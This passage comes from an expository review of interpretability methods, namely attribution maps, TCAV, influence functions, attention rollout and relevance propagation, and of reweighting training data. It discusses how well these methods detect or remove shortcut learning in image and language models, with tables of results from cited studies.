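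When the user tested for each signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart. Influence functions also worked when the test image contained the signal, because the highest-ranked training images then tended to contain it too.

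Each method requires the user to suspect the shortcut already. The user of an attribution map has to inspect an image with the tag and ask about the class that the tag indicates. The TCAV user has to think of "hospital tag" as a concept, and the user of influence functions has to start from a tagged image. Tests with a known shortcut therefore measure how well a method confirms an existing suspicion.

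Automating the choice of concepts did not solve this. Adebayo and colleagues cut images into segments and treated each as a possible concept. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

They also ran a study in which 200 people rated dog-breed models from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") for deployment. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

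| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (an attribution map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, lower than the 4 from people who saw none but still not a rejection. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. Of the participants, 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experts might do better, but they would still have to guess which signal to look for.

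### Tracing a shortcut to the training images

A model that has learned a shortcut can also make errors when the shortcut is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, but not of cows. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to tell the two apart. On test images without the square, the model often mistook sheep for cows.

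For one such sheep, Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method for image classifiers, highlighted mainly the animal. No map of the test image could have highlighted the missing square. Attention weights have the same limitation, since they can only be assigned to items in the input.

Bacha and George therefore highlight parts of the training images instead. They first score how strongly a training example $z$ bears on a test example $z'$, then calculate how that score responds to each pixel of the training image $x$:

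$$S(z,z')=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\,\nabla_\theta L(z')\big),\qquad \text{map}(x)=\nabla_x\,S(z,z')$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which changing those numbers raises the loss fastest. If the two images' directions are similar, a training step that lowers the loss on the training image will also tend to lower it on the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the training images with the highest scores were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the square.

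A separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered. Bacha and George kept only the 20% of pixels highlighted most strongly in a training image, took one more training step on it, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead. The advantage over random pixels was statistically significant for every share they tried from 10% to 60%.

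This method avoids one obstacle that Adebayo and colleagues identified, because the user does not need a test image that contains the shortcut. But the demonstration starts from a mistake on an image of a sheep without the square. If the test set had the same distribution as the training data, every sheep would have the square, and the developer might see no mistake to investigate. The square was also easy to see once highlighted, while a blur might be harder to notice.

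### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Planting shortcuts is harder with large language models because training one on altered data is expensive. In the fourth chapter of her dissertation, Serrano took the cheaper approach of getting known answers from sentences in which the next word depends on identifiable earlier words. One example, from a collection of grammar tests called BLiMP, is "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." The singular "hasn't" depends on "niece", and "senators" is a distraction. If a model gets the verb right, it should have used the evidence for a singular subject.

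Serrano compared two attribution methods, gradient times input and a gradient norm (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries), on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. She ranked the tokens (words and word pieces) before the verb and measured how far down the ranking the first token of true evidence appeared. On BLiMP with Llama 2, it appeared 35% of the way down the gradient norm ranking, compared with 53% for a random order.

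BLiMP sentences are odd, and a method might fail on them only because the model had nothing like them in its training data. The models predicted them poorly, with perplexities between 176 and 946. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. Serrano therefore used each model to generate sentences with distracting nouns, and annotated at least 100 per model by hand. Perplexity on these was between 26 and 43.

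She also collected model-written sentences that correctly named a book and its protagonist, such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and Dorothy, where the title is the evidence for the name. The table shows how far down each ranking one must go to reach the evidence, as an average percentage of the preceding tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Test sentences | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Random order |
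|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BLiMP | 35 | 54 | 53 |
| Llama 2 | Model-written grammar | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Llama 2 | Books | 34 | 24 | 21 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 32 | 50 | 53 |
| Mistral | Model-written grammar | 21 | 41 | 45 |
| Mistral | Books | 26 | 18 | 15 |
| OLMo | BLiMP | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| OLMo | Model-written grammar | 52 | 43 | 41 |
| OLMo | Books | 38 | 23 | 24 |

Serrano concludes that using more natural sentences does not change the recommendation. On both grammar sets, the gradient norm is the better choice for Llama 2 and Mistral, and neither method is useful for OLMo. The gradient norm's advantage is clear for Mistral, but for Llama 2 the two methods are almost tied on the model-written sentences.

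Changing the kind of evidence made a bigger difference. On the book sentences, the gradient norm was worse than a random order for all three models, and gradient times input was at best negligibly better than random. Because the book sentences were longer, Serrano split each set into shorter and longer halves, but in most cases the methods still did not beat a random order.

In the grammar tests, the methods explained why the model preferred one form of the verb to the other, such as "hasn't" to "haven't", but in the book tests they explained the name without comparing it with an alternative. This difference may also account for some of the reversal, and one of the book sets had only 38 sentences. Even so, the gradient norm's results on grammar would have given a developer no good reason to trust it on factual knowledge.

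Grammar remains a popular source of known answers because the evidence is easy to annotate. For example, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares attribution methods on a new set of subject-verb agreement sentences. Serrano's results suggest that researchers should not rely on a ranking from such a test to choose a method for other kinds of evidence.

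### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

A planted token has no other meaning, never occurs with the wrong label and is the only clue in its text. A natural shortcut such as "nobody" is less clear-cut, because a model needs the word's meaning to compare two sentences, and a few SNLI examples containing it have a label other than the usual one. A model may rely on such a word heavily in one sentence and hardly at all in the next, so there is no known ranking of the words to check an explanation against.

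Some natural shortcuts have no particular location in the input. Bastings and colleagues left word overlap between two sentences out of their tests because a reader would struggle to recognise an abstract pattern from a dozen highlighted words. A method could therefore pass all their tests and still be of little help with the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT.

Failing a planted test is more informative than passing one, because a method that misses a token that determines the label by itself is unlikely to be reliable on subtler cues in the same model. Bastings and colleagues suggest that developers plant the kind of shortcut they are worried about in their own data and use whichever method finds it. This is sensible, but it only covers the kinds of shortcut a developer has thought of.

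Experimenters can make planted evidence more realistic by adding complications one at a time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does this for methods that trace a language model's output to its training documents. The experimenters trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. Repeating the same evidence across documents and adding distracting documents each made the methods less accurate. The decisive evidence was usually in a few tokens, which the standard methods averaged together with the rest of the document. Scoring each document by its top tokens alone and changing the gradient together raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points on the same benchmark.

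## Attention in transformers and large language models

Most of the classifiers in the erasure and altered-weight experiments had one attention layer whose weights a person could inspect. BERT and current language models are transformers, which have many attention layers, so no single set of attention weights is enough to trace an answer back to the input. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by combining weights from different layers or by combining the weights with other information from the network.

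### Many layers and many heads

In a transformer, every token has its own query in every layer, so a layer produces a weight for each pair of tokens instead of one weight per token. Each layer also has several heads, which compute attention in parallel with different parameters. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 128 tokens, it produces 144 tables of 128 by 128 weights, or about 2.4 million weights in total.

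The simplest summary is an average over all layers and heads, which *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses as a baseline:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The average counts every head equally, although some matter much more than others. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) ranked heads by their relevance to the output and concluded that most of the contribution comes from a few specialised heads and that the other heads can be removed.

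In a transformer, as in a recurrent encoder, each token's representation includes information from other tokens, but a transformer mixes the representations again in every layer. By layer 12, an attention weight on the position of "superb" applies to a mixture of words.

Information also passes through the network by routes other than attention. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so information about a word can reach later layers at that word's position even if no attention head gives it any weight. Between the attention layers, feed-forward networks transform each vector separately, and the attention weights do not show these transformations.

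### Attention to separators and punctuation

BERT's input includes a separator token after each passage of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long with two separators. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would receive if attention were spread evenly. In the deepest layers, many heads put much of their attention on full stops and commas.

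Clark and colleagues think a head puts its weight on the separator when the head's function does not apply to the current word. For example, one head connects direct objects to their verbs, and when the current word is not a noun, it puts most of its weight on the separator. In support of this, they found that from layer 5 upwards, changing the weight on the separator would hardly change BERT's loss. Another possible explanation is that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use. But at the separator's own position, the heads put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves, so they were collecting very little. If Clark and colleagues are right, taking these weights at face value would overstate how much BERT relies on punctuation.

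Other weights were more informative. The head for direct objects put its largest weight on the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another head found the noun that goes with a word like "the" 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the fixed-distance method. No single head did well across all grammatical relations. BERT's attention therefore contains grammatical information, but this doesn't show that a particular prediction depends on it.

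### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

A large weight has little effect if it multiplies a very small vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that reaches the layer at position $j$, and $f$ combines the two transformations that the head applies to it. They proposed measuring token $j$'s contribution by $\|\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\|$, the length (or norm) of the vector that the head adds to the sum.

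Suppose a head in a transformer version of the film-review classifier has the following weights and vectors:

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "Gazette" | 0.15 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0.30 |
| "superb" | 0.05 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.05 |

The separator has 80% of the attention but contributes the least, and the newspaper's name contributes the most.

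Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT-base, separators with higher attention weights tended to have shorter vectors, so the two tended to cancel out. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, since a word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and only 0.06 with its attention weight.

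They then used a German-to-English translation model to test which measure better identified the source word behind each translated word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths. Averaged over all layers, it was 68.5% and 60.4%. Human annotators supplied the correct answers, so this tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

The correction fixes the toy example, but it scores vectors by length, which ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores, even though they cancel in the sum. The method also describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't show which words had already contributed to the vector at a given position, or whether later layers used the result.

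### Following attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to undo the mixing with a method called attention rollout. They average the heads in each layer and add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal, to represent the residual connection. They then multiply the layers together:

$$A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12 W^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

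Here $W^{(\ell)}$ is the table of average attention weights in layer $\ell$. Each row of $R$ divides one position's information among the original tokens.

For example, a two-layer network might make its prediction from a special classification token. In the first layer, "superb" puts 0.8 of its attention on "Gazette" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token puts 0.8 of its attention on the position of "superb" and 0.2 on that of "Gazette". Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in each layer, so after the first layer it treats the position of "superb" as 0.6 "superb" and 0.4 "Gazette". In the second layer, the classification token draws 0.5 from itself, 0.4 from this mixed position and 0.1 from the position of "Gazette". Rollout therefore gives "superb" 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and "Gazette" 0.4 × 0.4 +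 0.1 = 0.26, whereas the second layer's attention alone would make "superb" look four times as important as "Gazette".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They compared the attention ranking with a leave-one-out ranking, for which they replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word. They also tested attention flow, a slower method that treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from each input token. The average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were:

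| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout did much better than the raw weights of the last layer. However, the raw weights of the first layer did almost as well as rollout through all six layers, presumably because the tokens had not mixed yet. The gain was also much smaller on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. On 100 film-review sentences, its last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

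Attention rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so a heavily weighted separator token with a tiny value vector still gets a high score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout also gives the same scores regardless of which class is being explained.

Depth brings another difficulty. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured how much the rows of $R$ differ, using

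$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

If $\kappa$ is 0, every position has the same scores. In transformers that predict people's age from metabolic measurements, $\kappa$ fell as depth increased, so rollout revealed less and less about what distinguished one position from another. Biccari and colleagues found that rollout agreed somewhat with a gradient-based method on the top-ranked measurements but little across the full rankings. They use rollout to study how attention spreads information and explicitly do not treat it as a faithful explanation of the model.

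Rollout is harder to apply to models that generate text, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early tokens accumulate weight simply because more positions can attend to them, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards them without a correction. *AtMan* (2023) proposes a rival method based on suppressing attention to chosen tokens. The paper also adapted rollout to a generative model and tested both methods on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the rival. The researchers were comparing their own method with one designed for a different kind of model, but the gap is large.

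### Adding gradients and relevance

Relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs to each calculation in proportion to what they contributed. For a layer that adds up inputs $x_i$ multiplied by parameters $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$ and $R_i$ is the share that reaches input $i$. Suppose one position has a relevance of 0.6 and a value of 2, of which 0.5 came from its own word and 1.5 from "Gazette" through an earlier layer. The rule gives the word 0.15 and "Gazette" 0.45. Relevance can therefore follow information through the mixing, and unlike rollout it takes account of the values.

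Chefer and colleagues combined relevance with gradients. For each layer $b$, they compute

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)})^{+}\big]$$

and multiply the layers together as in rollout. $\nabla A$ holds the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, $R$ holds the relevance of each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The $+$ replaces negative results with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. Because the gradient belongs to one class, different classes can get different explanations.

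In the original toy classifier, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an output of 0.56, the gradient for each attention weight is the token's value. The total relevance of 1 is split equally between the attention weights and the values.

| Token | Gradient | Relevance of the weight | Gradient × relevance | Gradient × attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
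| "Gazette" | 2 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.6 |
| "slow" | −1 | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.1 |

"Gazette" scores far above the other words in both products. The word "slow" counts against the prediction, but its gradient and relevance are both negative, so their product is positive and the filter keeps it. The simpler product in the last column gives "slow" the correct sign, which is consistent with that product's good results in the test for sign errors by Liu and colleagues. In a deep network, relevance and gradients pass through the layers by different rules, so their signs need not match as they do here.

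Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over existing methods on images and text. Some of their image tests removed the most or least relevant pixels first and measured the effect on the classifier, which bears on faithfulness. Their other tests measured plausibility by checking whether an explanation covered the object in a picture or the passage that people had marked as the reason for a label.

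AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others introduced in 2024, carries relevance all the way from the output to the input, with special rules for attention and normalisation layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that earlier versions for transformers had skipped the feed-forward blocks. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the calculation as a form of gradient times input:

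$$R(x)=x\odot\tilde\nabla_x z$$

Here $z$ is the output and $\tilde\nabla_x$ is a gradient computed with modified rules. The method takes one backward pass, which is more computation than reading off the attention weights but far less than rerunning the model hundreds of times with different words removed.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) emphasises that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so scores remain comparable with the output. This property is useful, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. In the earlier example, giving the two words 0.3 each would also have preserved the total of 0.6.

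*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes AttnLRP as more faithful than methods that use only a forward pass, such as raw attention. But the rules for assigning relevance are still in dispute. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance methods for transformers have left out the relevance that belongs to tokens' positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how relevance scores disagree with the effects of removing tokens.

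### Raising attention in language models

If attention to a token determines how much the model uses it, raising that attention should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They raised attention to function tokens, meaning articles, common prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model hold on to earlier context. In every layer and head, they added a constant to the scores of these tokens before the softmax:

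$$\alpha'_j=\frac{e^{s_j+B_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+B_k}}$$

$B_j$ is $\delta$ for a function token and 0 for any other, and the values of $\delta$ tested went up to 2. At $\delta = 2$, the average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in the smaller Llama. If function tokens carry context forward and attention makes them effective, the models should have made better use of earlier text.

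| Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing and does not control it. The results suggest this, but the test was weak. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled, so a final rise of only 16–24% suggests either that function tokens already had around four fifths of the attention or that the intervention did less than intended. Dangal and Shakya also didn't check the redistribution at longer distances. They present the outcome as a change in behaviour but report it as a change in "degradation", and their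 only formula for it measures how attention falls with distance.

Dangal and Shakya's second argument comes from a retrieval test in which the model had to rank the right invented name above three others. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84% of the time and the smaller Llama 58.5%. Attention falls less steeply with distance in OPT, so it would predict OPT's better result, although Dangal and Shakya say it would predict the opposite. Stronger evidence for their argument is that both models did better at longer distances, even though attention was lower there. But the spacing between the facts also changed, so distance was not the only difference.

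### Whether attention finds the input behind an answer

A more direct test for current language models is to remove or keep the tokens that attention highlights. Huang and Chan compared explanation methods, including last-layer attention weights, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification and two text-generation datasets.

Attention did well on sufficiency, which measures how well the output is preserved when only the highest-scoring tokens are kept. It beat random scores on all five datasets in both models. Its average score was 0.49 in one model and 0.46 in the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores and 0.51 and 0.47 for the best methods. On long film reviews, attention had the highest score of all nine methods in one of the models.

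The comprehensiveness results were mixed. Removing the tokens that attention favoured changed the output more than removing random tokens in seven of the ten comparisons, including all four on text generation. On SST2's short sentences, it changed the output less than random removal in both models (0.30 against 0.31, and 0.34 against 0.47). The words that attention favoured there were enough to support the answer but often not necessary for it.

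These scores come from ordinary datasets, where nobody knows in advance which words the model used. Huang and Chan also found that most methods, including attention, beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept more than about half of the tokens. Such rankings are poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because a developer is usually looking for a few suspicious words.

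## Reweighting training data to remove a shortcut

One way to stop a model from using a known shortcut is to change how much each training example counts, without changing the model's design. In reweighting, the developer multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, choosing the weights so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Balancing one word

In SNLI's training set, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and in 13 examples with other labels. For the word to carry no information about the label, the contradictions should have a third of the total weight and the other 13 examples two thirds. If each of the 13 counts $w$ times as much as each contradiction, then

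$$13w = 2\times 2368,\qquad w\approx 364$$

When the average weight is set to 1, each contradiction counts as about a third of an ordinary example, and each of the 13 counts as about 122 ordinary examples. This calculation ignores every other word in the examples.

The price is that the training set becomes, in effect, much smaller. A standard measure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as precise as the weighted average:

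$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(2368+13\times 364)^2}{2368+13\times 364^2}\approx 29$$

The 2,381 examples have an effective sample size of at most about 29, which they reach only if the 13 share their weight equally. Collecting more contradictions would hardly help, because even an unlimited supply could not raise the effective sample size above 9 × 13/4, or 29.25. One labelling mistake among the 13 would count as much as 364 correctly labelled contradictions.

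### Balancing thousands of words at once

Most examples contain several skewed words, which can require opposite changes to the example's weight. A contradiction that contains both "nobody" and "outdoors" should count for less because of the first word and for more because of the second, which usually signals entailment. Serrano and colleagues therefore looked for a single set of weights that balances all the words at once.

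They give each training example $i$ a share $q_i$ of the total weight. Let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if example $i$ contains word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $K$ be the number of labels. The weights should satisfy

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i f_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[y_i=y]}{\sum_i q_i f_{ij}}=\frac1K\ \text{ for every word } j \text{ and label } y,\qquad \sum_i q_i=1,\qquad q_i\ge 0$$

The fraction on the left is the weighted share of label $y$ among the examples that contain word $j$. To take care of the last two conditions, Serrano and colleagues write the shares as a softmax of unrestricted numbers $z_i$:

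$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An optimiser then adjusts the $z_i$ to minimise the squared difference between the weighted share and $1/K$, summed over all words and labels. Training multiplies the loss on example $i$ by $nq_i$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the average weight is 1.

They included every word that occurs in at least 100 training examples, except words that never occur with one of the labels, such as "recess" in SNLI, because no weights can balance them. Besides SNLI and MNLI, they used QQP and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The table shows how far a label's share differed from an even balance, averaged over all words and labels.

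| Dataset | Training examples | Words balanced | Imbalance before | Imbalance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,367 | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| MNLI | 392,376 | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| QQP | 363,831 | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |

Imbalance fell by about 70% on QNLI and QQP but by only 30% on SNLI. The SNLI average understates the improvement for the 137 highly skewed words that Serrano and colleagues later used to test their models. Nearly all of these words became better balanced, often much better, or stayed about the same.

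On MNLI the weights nearly quadrupled the imbalance, from 0.022. Serrano and colleagues point out that MNLI had little imbalance to begin with, which made further improvement hard. That would explain a failure to improve but not an increase, since equal weights were one of the available solutions and would have kept the imbalance at 0.022. The optimiser minimised squared differences, while the table reports absolute ones, so the two could diverge somewhat, but it seems more likely that the optimiser settled on a poor solution. Serrano and colleagues dropped MNLI from the rest of the study.

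### What models learned from the reweighted data

They next trained three copies of RoBERTa-large on each reweighted dataset, with the same settings as for the original data. Accuracy on ordinary validation data changed by about a percentage point. They tested for the shortcuts with their permutation test, which checks whether a model is more accurate when the skewed words occur with their usual labels.

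RoBERTa might have picked up some of these associations from the text it read before this training. To rule that out, Serrano and colleagues also trained LSTMs from scratch, including their word vectors, on the same datasets and nothing else. The original paper had one LSTM for each version of a dataset, and Serrano added two more in her dissertation. These are the p-values:

| Model | Dataset | Original data | Reweighted data |
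|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | $1.9\times10^{-35}$, $1.1\times10^{-23}$, $2.2\times10^{-23}$ | $1.2\times10^{-14}$, $1.7\times10^{-14}$, $3.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| RoBERTa-large | QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 |
| RoBERTa-large | QQP | $2.4\times10^{-26}$, $2.6\times10^{-20}$, $2.3\times10^{-17}$ | $7.6\times10^{-20}$, $5.9\times10^{-7}$, $1.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| LSTM | SNLI | $5.9\times10^{-83}$, $7.4\times10^{-69}$, $9.5\times10^{-88}$ | $2.0\times10^{-75}$, $8.5\times10^{-64}$, $7.3\times10^{-54}$ |
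| LSTM | QNLI | $3.1\times10^{-61}$, $1.3\times10^{-42}$, $5.7\times10^{-55}$ | $1.6\times10^{-10}$, $1.4\times10^{-37}$, almost exactly 1 |
| LSTM | QQP | about $10^{-638}$, $10^{-168}$, $10^{-209}$ | about $10^{-762}$, and two too small to compute |

On SNLI and QQP, every model still favoured the usual labels, as did two of the three LSTMs trained on reweighted QNLI. The third LSTM's p-value was so close to 1 that the model must have been much more accurate on the unusual labels, as if the weights had overcorrected. RoBERTa showed at most weak signs of the shortcuts on QNLI even before reweighting, although the LSTMs trained on the same data relied on them heavily. Training data alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model picks up a shortcut.

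Because the test examples were the same each time, these p-values allow a rough comparison of the size of the bias, although they do not measure it directly. A p-value can be converted to a number of standard deviations from chance, and if a model's overall accuracy hardly changes, that number is roughly proportional to the gap in accuracy between usual and unusual labels. For RoBERTa, the average fell from about 10.7 to 7.6 on SNLI and from 9.4 to 6.0 on QQP, which suggests that reweighting closed about a third of the gap. For the LSTMs on SNLI, it closed only about a tenth. The results also varied between copies of the same model, with one RoBERTa still at 9.0 on reweighted QQP and another at 4.2.

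### Why the shortcuts survived

One of several explanations Serrano and colleagues offer is that the unusual examples may be poor quality. In SNLI, "favorite" is a sign of the neutral label, because a caption written from a photograph rarely shows what anyone's favourite thing is. An example with "favorite" and a different label may be odd or wrongly labelled, and reweighting makes it count for more.

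Reweighting also doesn't add variety. A large weight makes the 13 unusual examples of "nobody" count more in training, but they are still the same 13 sentence pairs, and a model can memorise them without learning anything that helps with a fourteenth. Serrano considers matching the variety of usual and unusual examples, but sees no easy way. Adding enough examples would require machine-written text, which may differ from human text in ways that create new clues. Removing examples is complicated because the same example can be usual for one of its words and unusual for another.

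The explanation Serrano and colleagues emphasise most is that balancing the labels for single words can unbalance them for combinations of words. They measured the label imbalance of 200 random bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) from each dataset before and after reweighting.

| Dataset | Bigram imbalance before | Bigram imbalance after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.134 | 0.173 |
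| QQP | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Suppose the bigram "red kayak" occurs in 30 examples, ten with each label, and one of the ten entailment examples also contains "nobody". If that example has a weight of 122 and the others have a weight of 1, entailment's share of the weight for "red kayak" rises from 33% to 87%. A model could then use bigrams to predict the label, even though single words no longer predict it.

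However, Serrano and colleagues did not test whether the models used the bigram imbalance they measured in the data. This explanation also fits the results across datasets poorly. Bigram imbalance rose clearly on QNLI, where RoBERTa showed no sign of bias after reweighting, and barely rose on QQP, where the bias persisted. Three datasets are too few to be sure, but the imbalance could be a side effect of the weights rather than the reason the shortcuts survived.

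### Whether large networks respond to weights

The weights may also have had little effect on the models. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weighting changes what a network learns early in training, but that the effect fades once the network classifies all its training examples correctly.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified model. When a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, the cross-entropy loss is approximately $e^{-sm}$, where $m$ is the example's distance from the boundary between the classes and $s$ is the overall scale of the network's parameters. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives

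$$w\,e^{-sm}=e^{-(sm-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 364 therefore only subtracts $\ln 364$, about 5.9, from $sm$. The network can always lower the loss by increasing $s$, and as $s$ grows, the fixed 5.9 matters less. Byrd and Lipton drew on a 2017 proof by Soudry and colleagues that, for linear models, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

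Byrd and Lipton tested whether something similar happens in real networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a classifier labelled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting points. (The first figure comes from majority votes of nine models, which remove some of the random variation, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

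BERT-base behaved similarly when trained to recognise paraphrases, but its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Developers usually train BERT for three or four. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, which fits the theory because the penalty stops $s$ from growing. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, also restored some of it, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. The size of the effect then depends on a setting unrelated to the weights, so a developer who calculates that an example should count 364 times as much cannot be sure that it will.

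Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still cites Byrd and Lipton's experiments as the main evidence on how weighting behaves in large networks.

This probably explains part of what Serrano and colleagues found. They cite Byrd and Lipton, but their experiments cannot show whether the weights failed to balance the data or the model stopped responding to them. They trained RoBERTa for 15 passes, more than usual but far fewer than the 100 that BERT needed. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole classes, whereas the weights for "nobody" fall on a few examples within each class. Measuring the gap between usual and unusual labels after every pass would help, since a gap that shrank early and then widened would suggest that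 the weights' effect had faded.

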